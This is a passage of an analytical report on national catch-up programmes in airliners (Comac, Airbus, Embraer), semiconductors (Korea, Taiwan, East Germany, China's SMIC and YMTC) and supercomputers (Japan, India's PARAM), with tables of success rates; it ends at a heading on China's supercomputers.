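By the end of September 2026 Comac had delivered 188 C909s and 43 C919s (马, 2026, *国产客机C909今年已载客超814万*), and Chinese-built aircraft made up 4.9% of China's airline fleet. All the C919s went to Chinese operators. Comac delivered only eleven of them in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). Airbus delivers about that many A320-family jets in a week. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that Comac's deliveries fell 35% and links the fall to trade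 tensions that restricted access to Western engines and electronics. The US Commerce Department has also limited the number of parts it licenses for export to Comac (ch-aviation, *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC*).

Low output keeps costs high. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright showed that the labour needed for each aircraft falls by about a fifth whenever the total number built doubles. Airbus has delivered more than 12,000 A320-family jets, about eight doublings beyond Comac's 43. By Wright's rule, Airbus would need about 17% (0.8⁸) of the labour that Comac needs for each aircraft. The real gap is smaller, because the gains flatten out on long production runs and Comac can buy modern tools, but a new maker still has far to go before it can match a leader's price.

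Foreign sales have begun with the smaller jet. Wu counts nine C909s with airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam, most of them on leases that Chinese companies arranged or supported. Air Cambodia has ordered 20 more, with the first due in the second half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Air Cambodia orders 20 Chinese-built C909 regional jets* (2026). Without a Western certificate, China has had to win acceptance one country at a time. Indonesia, for example, required emergency evacuation tests and 100 hours of trial flights. Comac sent engineers to Indonesia and Laos months before the first deliveries to avoid the support problems that had hurt the Superjet and an earlier Chinese turboprop.

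No foreign airline operates the C919 yet. EASA is evaluating it in four steps, the third of which includes flight tests. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) cites two sources for that finding, who did not expect approval soon. *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) reports that an executive of the airline's parent company says Western approval would improve the jet's chances. China may also be using its own market as leverage. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports a claim that Airbus deliveries in China have been delayed because European approval of the C919 is slow.

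Embraer no longer has this problem. Brazilian, American and European regulators all certified its Phenom 300EV business jet little more than a month after the company unveiled it, according to *Le Phenom 300EV d'Embraer est certifié par l'ANAC, la FAA et l'EASA* (Drab, 2026). The jet is a new version of an existing aircraft, which makes it much easier to approve than a new airliner, but Embraer also has four decades of experience with those regulators.

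### Why engines are harder

Every airliner discussed here first flew with engines from Western companies or, in the Superjet's case, from a joint venture with one. Building a jet engine that airlines will buy is much harder than building one that runs. The gas that hits the first turbine blades is hotter than the melting point of their metal, so each blade needs internal channels for cooling air and a heat-resistant coating. Manufacturers also cast each blade as a single crystal, because otherwise it would slowly stretch along the boundaries between crystals. The engine must last for many thousands of flights, and some kinds of wear appear only after years in service. A competitor that has sold thousands of engines has already seen them. Airlines also spend so much on fuel that they may reject an engine that burns a few per cent more than its rivals.

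China can already build smaller aircraft engines. The AES100, a 1,000-kilowatt engine that powers a tiltrotor aircraft, has design and production certificates, according to Global Times' *China’s homegrown AES100 engine completes first flight test using domestically produced SAF* (2026).

The airliner engine is taking longer. In 2009 China set up a company to develop one, and its CJ-1000A has now completed most of its certification tests, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026). Approval could come in 2027 or 2028. The engine must then fly on a C919, and regulators will treat the change as a major redesign, rechecking the structural loads, the airflow over the wing and how the engine works with the flight controls. Airlines are therefore unlikely to carry passengers with it much before the end of the decade, about twenty years after the company was founded.

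The makers of China's CJ-1000A engine aim for it to burn 7% less fuel than the American-French LEAP-1C, which powers the C919 today. That would be impressive for a first product, but LEAP's maker is working on an engine for the mid-2030s that it hopes will burn at least 20% less than current ones. China has reason to continue even if its engine falls short, because having its own would let it keep building aircraft if the United States again suspended exports of the LEAP-1C, as it did for a time in 2025. The engine might not help China export aircraft, since replacing foreign systems with Chinese ones could, according to CAPA, make foreign airlines harder to win over.

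### Whether Airbus belongs in the class

Airbus is the most successful case on the list and the least like a newcomer. France and West Germany founded it in 1970, and Spain joined the next year. France had already built the Caravelle, a successful short-haul jet, and was developing the supersonic Concorde with Britain. British industry also made the wings for Airbus. These countries knew how to design and certify an airliner, but they lacked a company large enough to compete with Boeing.

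Airbus still fits the definition of a catch-up programme, because governments lent it money for a stated purpose and it set out to match American wide-body jets. Sales were slow despite that experience. Its first aircraft, the A300, went more than a year without a new order in 1976 and early 1977. Eastern Airlines, an American carrier, then tried four almost free of charge and ordered 23 in 1978. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it began.

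If we excluded Airbus, we would also have to apply the same test to other cases. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's airliner industry before it built the Superjet, and Japan had produced tens of thousands of military aircraft by 1945. We keep Airbus on the main list and also give success rates without it.

### The count

China's projects count as one because the government kept returning to the same aim. Japan's count as two because the YS-11 and SpaceJet were different kinds of aircraft, developed by different organisations more than forty years apart. The CBA-123 counts as Argentina's entry because Brazil already has Embraer as its entry. Indonesia and Romania count as having reached the capability with the CN-235 and the BAC 1-11, although neither country designed its aircraft alone.

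| Programme | Certified | Sold to foreign airlines | Competitive ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe: Airbus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil: Embraer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan: YS-11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia: Superjet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia: IPTN | Yes, in Indonesia | No | No |
| Romania: Romaero | Yes, under licence | No | No |
| Japan: SpaceJet | No | No | No |
| Argentina: CBA-123 | No | No | No |
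| China: Comac | Yes | Open | Open |

China's second and third grades remain undecided because the C909 has few foreign sales so far, and those rely on Chinese support, while the C919 has no foreign sales.

All four programmes that never sold to foreign airlines flew at least one aircraft, and they ended when their backers stopped paying. They count as abandoned, in Indonesia's case under pressure. Excluding abandoned programmes would give a 100% success rate for foreign sales (four of four), but that rate would be useless as a forecast because airliner programmes usually fail by running out of money.

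| How the attempts are counted | Certified | Sold to foreign airlines | Competitive ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main list | 7 / 9 (78%) | 4 / 8 (50%) | 2 / 8 (25%) |
| Airbus left out | 6 / 8 (75%) | 3 / 7 (43%) | 1 / 7 (14%) |
| Airbus and the Superjet left out | 5 / 7 (71%) | 2 / 6 (33%) | 1 / 6 (17%) |
| Japan counted once, by the SpaceJet | 6 / 8 (75%) | 3 / 7 (43%) | 2 / 7 (29%) |
| India and Iran added, which built foreign turboprops under licence for home use | 9 / 11 (82%) | 4 / 10 (40%) | 2 / 10 (20%) |

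On the main list, the rule of succession gives a new programme a 73% chance of certifying an airliner (interval 40% to 97%), a 50% chance of selling it to foreign airlines (16% to 84%) and a 30% chance of still being competitive ten years later (3% to 65%). If Airbus and the Superjet are excluded, the chance of still being competitive falls to 25% (under 1% to 64%).

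## Semiconductors: reaching the leading edge and staying there

A chip factory's best process is out of date in two or three years, whereas Airbus has sold the A320 family for nearly forty. A state that catches up with the leading chipmakers has to do so again before it has recovered the cost of the first attempt. Many governments have tried, and nearly all managed to make chips of some kind.

### What a generation is, and who can still make the latest one

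Chipmakers print circuits on silicon wafers with light, a step called lithography. Each new generation of the process, or node, packs the transistors more tightly. According to WikiChip's *Technology Node*, a full step shrinks lengths to about 0.7 times their previous size, which halves the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and doubles the number that fit on a chip. Node names such as "7 nanometres" once referred to a measured length but are now only labels.

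Each generation of chips costs more to make than the last because it needs more processing steps and better machines. OECD's *The chip landscape* reports that nodes of 40 nanometres and below depend on immersion lithography, which shines the light through a film of water. Nodes of 5 nanometres and below need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The consultancy IBS puts the cost of a 2-nanometre factory making 50,000 wafers a month at $28 billion, $8 billion more than a 3-nanometre one (Morphy, *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*). Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates about $16 billion for the same capacity at 5 nanometres. These figures are consultants' estimates, but they rise with each generation.

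Most companies have stopped trying to keep up with the leading edge. WikiChip lists the firms that had an advanced factory at each node for logic chips, which do the computing.

| Node | Introduced | Firms listed |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 27 |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 14 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 10 |
| The most advanced node in 2020 | – | 3 |

The early figures are slightly too high because the list includes some latecomers. For example, it counts both Cypress and SkyWater, although SkyWater took over a Cypress factory in 2017. The decline is still real, and only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States remain. All three began making 2-nanometre-class chips in 2025. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) notes that two other large manufacturers, UMC and GlobalFoundries, chose not to invest in competing at the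 leading edge.

A programme reached the capability if it made working chips in its own plant. It reached the frontier if it produced logic or memory chips in quantity, no more than one full node behind the leaders, and it stayed there if it was still doing so ten years later.

### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

The best account of how latecomers entered the semiconductor industry is *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), which found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

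From the 1950s, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, decided which firms could license foreign technology, and in 40% of the cases submitted for approval it forced changes that favoured the Japanese side. Japanese firms were already competent when MITI launched the VLSI project in 1976. The project brought five computer makers together to match the chips that IBM was expected to build next, and the state paid about two-fifths of its budget of roughly 70 billion yen. The project ended in 1980, and within a few years Japanese firms were making most of the world's memory chips.

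Taiwan had no large electronics firms to work with, so the state did the early work itself. In 1976 its research institute, ITRI, licensed an ageing chipmaking process from the American company RCA, sent engineers there to train and built a pilot plant. The institute then passed the technology to new companies, including UMC and, in 1987, TSMC. The government put up nearly half of TSMC's capital and the Dutch firm Philips more than a quarter. TSMC began about two generations behind and took more than a decade to catch up. It did so by making chips that other companies had designed, known as the foundry model. Bown and Wang (2024) count this model among the defining traits of the modern industry.

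South Korea's case is the easiest to follow step by step, because memory chips have clear generations, each holding four times as much data as the last.

South Korea's government named semiconductors as a strategic product in its plan for 1977 to 1981, when income per head was $459, about the same as Guatemala's. It set up an industrial estate for chips and computers, protected the home market and created a research institute, ETRI. At the time, Korean firms mostly assembled chips or made simple ones for watches and household goods.

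In 1983 Samsung decided to make memory chips, skipped the lower capacities and licensed a 64-kilobit design from the American firm Micron. It had a working chip by the end of the year, about four years after the leaders. Samsung and its two Korean rivals, Goldstar and Hyundai, signed twenty-two technology agreements with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, according to Goldberg and colleagues, and each bought companies based in the United States for their engineers. Japanese firms shared much less technology because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

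Samsung's lag then fell with each generation, from about two years at 256 kilobits to one year at one megabit and six months at four megabits. For the four-megabit chip, ETRI ran a joint project with all three companies from 1986 to 1989. It cost about $110 million, and the state paid more than half. In 1992 Samsung was among the first in the world with a 64-megabit chip.

The research money was small compared with the cost of the factories, which the companies paid for themselves, often with cheap credit. Memory prices collapsed in 1985 and Samsung's chip business lost heavily, but the rest of the group could cover the losses. Samsung was also lucky that in 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that raised the price of Japanese memory chips, just as Samsung had capacity to sell. A programme with the same engineers but less money could easily have ended then.

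### East Germany

East Germany aimed at the same product in the same decade. Its ruling party decided in 1977 to build up microelectronics, partly because Western export controls kept the country from buying advanced chips and the machines to make them. By common estimates, the government spent about 14 billion marks on production facilities between 1986 and 1990 and a similar sum on research. It spent billions more in hard currency on Western equipment, much of it smuggled, and secretly bought memory chip know-how from Toshiba.

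In September 1988 the director of the Carl Zeiss Jena combine handed East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, a sample of a one-megabit memory chip. The chip itself was about one generation behind, since the leading companies were then testing four-megabit chips. But the Dresden plant made only some tens of thousands on a pilot line before the state collapsed, while Toshiba was making millions a month.

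In October 1989 the head of East Germany's planning commission, Gerhard Schürer, told the leadership that each of the older 256-kilobit chips cost 534 marks to make, when the world price was four or five West German marks. East Germany had about 16 million people and few customers for its chips outside the Soviet bloc. It also tried to make far more types of component than a country of its size could produce cheaply. South Korea sold the same chip to American computer makers and used the income to build the next plant.

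East Germany therefore developed the capability to make chips but did not reach the frontier. Its spending still had some benefit, because the engineers it had trained later helped draw Siemens and the American firm AMD to Dresden, now the centre of chipmaking in Europe.

### Five other programmes

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built Zelenograd, a city for microelectronics, and the responsible ministry chose to copy American chips. Copying can start only after the original is on sale, and by then the leaders are working on its successor. Soviet chips went into the country's missiles and computers, but by the 1980s they were several generations behind.

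The Joint European Submicron Silicon programme, JESSI, ran from 1989 to 1996. Its planned budget was close to four billion ECU, the unit that preceded the euro, and about half was public money. When it ended, Siemens, Philips and the French-Italian firm SGS-Thomson were all within a generation of the leaders. SGS-Thomson's successor, STMicroelectronics, is still on WikiChip's list at 45 nanometres, so Europe passes the ten-year test, although it then dropped out.

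Singapore's state-owned technology group founded Chartered Semiconductor in 1987. Chartered joined an alliance led by IBM and by 2005 was making 90-nanometre chips, at most one generation behind the leading edge, but it seldom made a profit. An investment fund owned by Abu Dhabi bought it in 2009 and merged it into GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund backed SilTerra, which began production in 2001 and never moved much beyond the 180- and 130-nanometre processes of its early years. It lost money for most of its life, and the fund sold it in 2021 for 273 million ringgit, about $65 million. This report counts SilTerra as short of the frontier because it made few 180-nanometre chips when that process was new. That grade is debatable, since the process was not far behind the leaders at the time.

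Brazil's CEITEC is the weakest of the five. The federal government set up the company in 2008 and spent several hundred million reais on a factory that used a 600-nanometre process when the leaders were at 45. Its best-known product was an identification tag for cattle. One government ordered its liquidation in 2020 and the next reversed the order in 2023. Even its first grade is doubtful, because foreign plants made many of its wafers.

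India is harder to grade. Its state factory at Mohali began making chips in 1984 and had developed a fairly modern process by 1989, when a fire destroyed it. It reopened and still makes 180-nanometre chips. In 2021 the government announced about $10 billion for new plants, including a 28-nanometre factory that the Tata group is building with a Taiwanese partner. Goldberg and colleagues rank India fourth by the money it committed to chips between 2010 and 2022. India earns the first grade for the Mohali plant, but the other two are undecided.

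### China: the funds and the failures

China has backed a chip industry since the 1960s, but Goldberg and colleagues conclude that it has not reached the technological frontier in any part of the supply chain. They cite Chinese market shares of 7% in fabrication, 5% in chip design and 1% in chipmaking tools, though these figures predate much of the recent growth. They favour the political scientist John Minnich's explanation that until the 2010s China bought too few chips for its own use to demand technology in return for access to its market.

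The current effort dates from 2014, when the government created a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund. Outside estimates of its spending vary. Goldberg and colleagues found one estimate of more than $16.3 billion by September 2015 and another of $47 billion in total, and neither includes the large sums from provinces and cities. In 2024 the government added a third phase worth 344 billion yuan, also about $47 billion. According to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, corruption and waste have affected the fund to some extent, and it is unclear how much more money the leading firms can absorb. In 2022 investigators detained several of the fund's managers.

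The worst failure was Hongxin Semiconductor, or HSMC, in Wuhan. Its founders had no record in chipmaking, but in 2017 they persuaded a district government to back a factory with a planned budget of 128 billion yuan. They hired a former head of research at TSMC and promised 14-nanometre chips, then 7-nanometre ones. The company bought one advanced lithography machine from ASML, pledged it to a bank as security for a loan, and ran out of money in 2020. The district took over the site and dismissed the staff the next year, when the plant had still not made a chip.

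The count below leaves out HSMC because it is by state. If it counted each factory separately, China and India would add several failures at the first grade, and the near-perfect success rate for making chips at all would fall sharply.

### China: memory

China's clearest gains are in memory. YMTC, founded in Wuhan in 2016, makes flash memory, the kind that stores data in phones. The main measure of progress in flash memory is the number of layers of cells in a chip. In late 2022 YMTC was selling chips with 232 layers, as many as any competitor's. The United States put YMTC on a trade blacklist that December. The company replaced some of its American machines with Chinese ones and has since added more layers.

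CXMT, founded in Hefei in the same year with city funding, makes working memory for computers. It drew on designs from Qimonda, a German firm that went bankrupt in 2009, and is still a generation or more behind Samsung. A third company, Fujian Jinhua, was about to start production in 2018 when the United States barred American firms from supplying it, and its plans collapsed.

OECD figures for September 2025 put China second in the world in capacity for standard memory chips, with 2.37 million wafers a month against South Korea's 4.58 million. But the figures count capacity by factory location, so China's total includes large plants owned by Samsung and SK Hynix.

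### China: SMIC and the machines it cannot buy

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, began making 90-nanometre chips in 2006, when the leaders were moving to 65. It was one generation behind, which counts as having reached the frontier. By the time it began making 28-nanometre chips in 2015, Samsung and TSMC were introducing 14 and 16, and the gap had grown to two generations.

Export controls have since become China's main obstacle. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. It tightened its own rules sharply in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of more advanced immersion lithography machines the following year.

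SMIC got round the lack of EUV by exposing the same layer of a chip several times with immersion machines, shifting the pattern slightly each time, which draws finer lines than one exposure can. The extra exposures make production slower and more expensive and add defects. SMIC still used the method to make a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 and a denser one, close to a 5-nanometre chip, in 2025. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are now at 2 nanometres, so SMIC remains at least two generations behind. Its output of advanced chips also limits how many AI chips Chinese firms can buy.

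SMIC has plenty of customers. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion and its profit more than doubled, with 90.8% of sales in China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). TSMC's revenue a year earlier was about ten times that. Much of the Chinese industry's growth is in older chips. The OECD estimates that China can make 4.23 million wafers a month for logic chips of 20 nanometres and above, more than Taiwan and Japan together, but only 0.39 million for more advanced chips, compared with Taiwan's 1.55 million. A US Commerce Department study (BIS) found that chips from Chinese foundries made up less than 2% of sales at the American suppliers it surveyed, though several of them already felt pressure on prices.

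China is furthest behind in lithography, the printing of circuits on wafers. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) relays a report that Chinese immersion lithography machines have entered mass production, with about five due in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the main Chinese maker, says that more than 90% of the key components in its lithography machines are domestic (*China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, DIGITIMES, 2026), but the machines cannot work without the remaining foreign ones.

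China also has a prototype EUV machine. TrendForce (2025) summarises a Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers built it from parts of older ASML systems and finished it in early 2025. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips by August 2026. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took well over a decade to get from its first prototypes to machines that factories could use for production, so even 2030 looks ambitious.

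On this record, the controls have slowed China but not stopped it. They have also helped Chinese toolmakers win customers such as SMIC and YMTC, which would have preferred to keep buying abroad.

### Subsidies, learning and foreign knowledge

Economists usually justify chip subsidies with learning by doing, the tendency of costs to fall with experience, which Wright found in aircraft factories. Goldberg and colleagues estimated this effect from 17,089 survey responses about orders that chip designers placed with foundries between 2004 and 2019. In their model, a producer's experience with a type of chip is everything it has made of that type, plus 18% of what it has made of other types and 14% of what the rest of the world has made of the same type. They estimate that each doubling of experience cuts costs by about 22% (95% interval 16% to 28%).

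The 14% matters most to a latecomer. If a newcomer has made 20 batches of one type of chip and the rest of the world has made 1,000, its effective experience is 160 batches (20 + 0.14 × 1,000). If the leaders could stop it from learning from them, its experience would be only 20 batches and its costs would be about twice as high. South Korea was able to learn from the leaders, while East Germany was almost completely shut out.

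The estimate has weak points. The survey does not identify individual factories, so the model treats each country as one producer, and it leaves out memory chips. The model also infers learning from prices. Chinese foundries charged less than the leaders from the day they entered a new node, which the model attributes partly to knowledge from abroad, but subsidies in the first years would have produced much the same prices, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot rule this out. It also suggests that buyers and machine makers such as ASML probably carry know-how from one factory to another, but its data cannot show this. The result is consistent with the histories, in which every successful latecomer had foreign partners willing to teach it.

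The study also compares government support across countries. After allowing for wages, chip quality and the type of process, production cost 6.3% less in China than in Taiwan, which the study attributes to subsidies. The gap with Taiwan was 6.8% for Japan, 6.6% for South Korea and 4.3% for the United States. China's support was not exceptional by this measure, or relative to the size of its market. If that is right, the amount of money does not explain why China did worse than South Korea. The study puts more weight on access to technology, which American firms sold to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all American allies during the Cold War.

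Foreign help is not enough, however. Malaysia and Brazil both licensed their processes from willing partners and neither came close to the leaders.

### Two programmes in progress

Japan stopped making leading-edge logic chips in the 2000s and is trying to return through Rapidus, a company that the government and eight large firms set up in 2022. Rapidus licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM and produced working test transistors in July 2025. It plans mass production in 2027, and the government has promised it nearly 3 trillion yen, about $19 billion. Japan's own logic factories had not advanced beyond about 40 nanometres, so Rapidus is attempting a bigger jump than Samsung made in 1983. It has few customers so far.

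The European Union's 2023 Chips Act aimed to raise Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030, a target that requires more output whenever other regions build more. It came with an estimated €86 billion of investment (Belga News Agency, *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors*). The European Court of Auditors, in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), judged the target highly unlikely to be met. The European Commission itself forecast a rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030 (quoted by EUbusiness). The auditors also warned that so much of the money depends on a few large projects that losing one would hurt the whole sector. In July 2025, three months after their report, Intel cancelled the largest project, a plant at Magdeburg in Germany. The Commission proposed a second act in June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0*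 (2026), the first concentrated too much on building very large factories.

### The count

Rapidus and the EU Chips Act are separate entries from the VLSI project and JESSI because new organisations began them decades after the earlier programmes ended. The outcomes of both are still undecided, so they do not affect the success rates.

| Programme | Made chips | Reached the frontier | Stayed ten years |
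|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: VLSI project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea: memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan: ITRI and TSMC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Europe: JESSI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore: Chartered | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Soviet Union | Yes | No | No |
| East Germany | Yes | No | No |
| Malaysia: SilTerra | Yes | No | No |
| Brazil: CEITEC | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Open | Open |
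| Japan: Rapidus | Open | Open | Open |
| Europe: EU Chips Act | Open | Open | Open |

China's third grade is open because YMTC did not reach the frontier in flash memory until 2022. If it were based on SMIC alone, the grade would be "no".

All eleven programmes with a known result made chips (interval 72% to 100%). Six of ten reached the frontier (60%, interval 26% to 88%), and four of nine were still there ten years later (44%, interval 14% to 79%). Under the rule of succession, a new programme would have a 92% chance of making chips, a 58% chance of reaching the frontier and a 45% chance of still being there ten years later.

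| How the attempts are counted | Made chips | Reached the frontier | Stayed ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main list | 11 / 11 (100%) | 6 / 10 (60%) | 4 / 9 (44%) |
| Brazil counted as failing to make chips | 10 / 11 (91%) | 6 / 10 (60%) | 4 / 9 (44%) |
| Malaysia counted as reaching the frontier | 11 / 11 (100%) | 7 / 10 (70%) | 4 / 9 (44%) |
| China judged on logic chips alone | 11 / 11 (100%) | 6 / 10 (60%) | 4 / 10 (40%) |
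| China counted as never reaching the frontier, as Goldberg and colleagues hold | 11 / 11 (100%) | 5 / 10 (50%) | 4 / 10 (40%) |
| Japan and Europe judged only by their current programmes | 9 / 9 (100%) | 4 / 8 (50%) | 2 / 7 (29%) |

The ten-year test is lenient, since only two of the four programmes that passed it, South Korea's and Taiwan's, led to firms that make the most advanced logic chips today. Japan is still near the front in flash memory, through Kioxia, but no longer in logic, and Europe is not at the frontier in either.

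The dates matter more for a government starting now. All four began before 1990, when a leading factory cost hundreds of millions of dollars rather than the tens of billions it costs now. The two finished programmes that began later, Malaysia's and Brazil's, did not reach the frontier. With no successes in two attempts, the rule of succession gives a 25% chance of success, with an interval from zero to 84%. China's drive since 2014 reached the frontier in flash memory, and counting it as a new programme makes the record one success in three and raises the forecast to 40%.

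## Supercomputers: buying speed and building it

A state that cannot make advanced chips can still own a very fast computer by buying the chips and connecting thousands of them. Public debate about supercomputers tends to merge the aim of owning one of the world's fastest machines with the aim of building one from processors designed at home. Germany achieved the first in 2025 with JUPITER, which runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. Japan achieved both in 2020 with Fugaku, whose processor came from the Japanese company Fujitsu.

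The main evidence on both aims is the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest known supercomputers published every June and November. Owners submit their own results on a benchmark called Linpack, which measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of linear equations. The leading machine ran at about 60 gigaflops (60 billion calculations a second) in June 1993 and 2.2 exaflops (2.2 billion billion) in 2026, so the top speed has doubled about every 16 months.

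A machine counts here as at most one generation behind the leaders if it ranked among the world's twenty fastest. In June 2026 the twentieth-fastest machine ran at 137 petaflops (0.137 exaflops), a sixteenth of the leader's speed. At the historical pace, the leaders become sixteen times faster in a little over five years, roughly the working life of a supercomputer.

Eleven countries host at least one of the top twenty machines in the June 2026 list compiled by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), but only the United States, China and Japan host one with processors designed at home. Intel and AMD supplied the main processors for 91.6% of the 500 systems on the full list, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and NVIDIA counts another 26 that use its Grace processor. Three American firms therefore supplied the main processors for about 97% of the systems.

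### Machines missing from the list

Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that China had 18 systems on the November 2026 list and the United States had 163. In November 2019 China had 228, more than any other country. Much of the drop is because Chinese centres no longer submit results. They stopped reporting their fastest machines around 2021, when the United States was adding Chinese supercomputer centres to its trade blacklist.

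Data Center Dynamics estimates the speed of two of the missing machines at about 1.05 exaflops for OceanLight, which China completed in 2021, and 1.3 for Tianhe-3. At those speeds, both were more than twice as fast as Fugaku, which officially led the Top500 list until 2022. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who co-founded the list, complained that such gaps "alter the historical information that the list conveys", as quoted in Chik's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*.

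Some American machines are missing from the list too. The national centre in Illinois kept Blue Waters off it because it considered Linpack a poor measure of useful work. Companies seldom submit the clusters they use for AI. The November 2026 edition had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres taking the new hardware. A country's best machine may therefore rank twentieth on the list but be well outside the true top twenty.

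### Japan's two projects and what followed

After its VLSI project for chips, MITI started two computer projects in the early 1980s. One of them, the Superspeed project, had a budget of about 23 billion yen and a target of 10 gigaflops, some sixty times the peak speed of the Cray-1, the American machine that had dominated the field since 1976. It spent much of the money on experimental circuits that never reached a commercial supercomputer. Meanwhile, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC built supercomputers out of their mainframe businesses. NEC's SX-2 had a peak speed of 1.3 gigaflops in 1985, compared with 1.9 for that year's Cray-2.

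Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost more than 50 billion yen. It was meant to produce computers that could reason from stored facts and rules, then the favoured approach to AI. Its prototypes worked, but they needed their own programming language, and ordinary workstations improved so quickly that few people had a reason to switch. No other country had such a machine, so this was not a catch-up programme and is not in the count.

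Japan stayed among the leaders in supercomputing because public laboratories kept ordering very large machines from Japanese firms. The Earth Simulator of 2002 was five times as fast as the best American computer, and the K computer of 2011 was four times as fast as its nearest rival. NEC and Hitachi pulled out of the K project in 2009 to save money, which left Fujitsu as the only designer. Fugaku's successor, planned for around 2030, will combine a Fujitsu processor with Nvidia accelerators, so even Japan is partly giving up the aim of building its own technology.

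### The Soviet Union and West Germany

The Soviet Union could not freely buy supercomputers from abroad. In 1977 the Carter administration blocked the sale of a large Control Data computer that the Soviet weather service wanted. The domestic alternative was the Elbrus line, designed mainly for missile defence and other military work. Elbrus-2, finished in the mid-1980s, reached about 125 million operations a second with ten processors, roughly a fifteenth of the Cray-2's peak. The Elbrus designers had sound ideas about making processors work together, but they depended on the lagging Soviet chip industry. A successor, Elbrus-3, never went into production.

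West Germany tried a different route with the Suprenum programme, which ran from 1985 to about 1990. Its machine linked 256 small computers, each with American processors, and had a peak speed of 5 gigaflops. By then NEC was selling a machine with a peak of 22 gigaflops. The Suprenum machine worked, and for a time it was among the fastest of its type, but American companies were selling similar machines with better software, and it found hardly any customers.

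### Why cheap processors let latecomers in

Until the late 1980s the fastest computers had a few very powerful processors that their makers designed specially and sold in small numbers. A latecomer had to match that design work before it could compete. Ordinary microprocessors, which firms sold by the million for desktop computers, were much slower but improving faster. Engineers could link hundreds of them to get a high total speed without designing a processor. In 1994 NASA researchers connected sixteen ordinary PCs into a cluster called Beowulf, and free software soon let universities copy the idea. Intel's ASCI Red, the first machine to pass a trillion calculations a second, used thousands of processors of a type also found in office computers.

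The drawback is that most programs contain some steps that must run one after another. If *s* is the share of the work that cannot be split up, then *n* processors speed the program up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that cannot be split among processors limits the speed-up from adding more of them. With 256 processors and 5% of the work unsplittable, the speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.95 / 256), or about 19 instead of 256. Linking cheap processors therefore moved the difficulty from chip design to networks and software. This suited latecomers better, since networks and software required good programmers more than expensive factories.

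### India: PARAM

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a two-processor Cray X-MP. The United States refused, fearing that India would use it for nuclear weapons or missiles, or that the technology would leak to the Soviet Union. It eventually sold India a smaller model for forecasting the monsoon, under strict conditions.

In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, or C-DAC, under the engineer Vijay Bhatkar. It gave him three years and about 300 million rupees, some $20 million, to build an alternative to the Cray that India had been refused. C-DAC chose the transputer, a microprocessor with built-in links to neighbouring chips, made by Inmos, a company the British government had founded. PARAM 8000 was ready in 1991, on schedule. With 256 transputers, it had a peak speed of about 1 gigaflop, more than twice that of the Cray and about a twentieth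 that of the NEC machine that was then the fastest.

By Amdahl's law, PARAM would reach about 73 megaflops on a program in which 5% of the work can't be split among processors. That is a third of one Cray processor's peak speed, so it is misleading to describe PARAM as many times faster than the Cray, as Indian accounts often do. PARAM was still an achievement for the money, and C-DAC sold a few abroad.

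The weakness of this approach was that each new PARAM depended on a foreign company's latest product. Inmos was years late with a faster transputer, so C-DAC moved to an Intel chip, then to Sun's processors and later to IBM's. The gap to the leader widened. In 2003, PARAM Padma became the first PARAM to enter the TOP500, at number 171, with less than a sixtieth of the speed of the leader, the Earth Simulator. India's best result came from a private company, Tata, whose EKA, a cluster of Intel processors, ranked fourth in November 2007.

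### China: from Intel chips to its own

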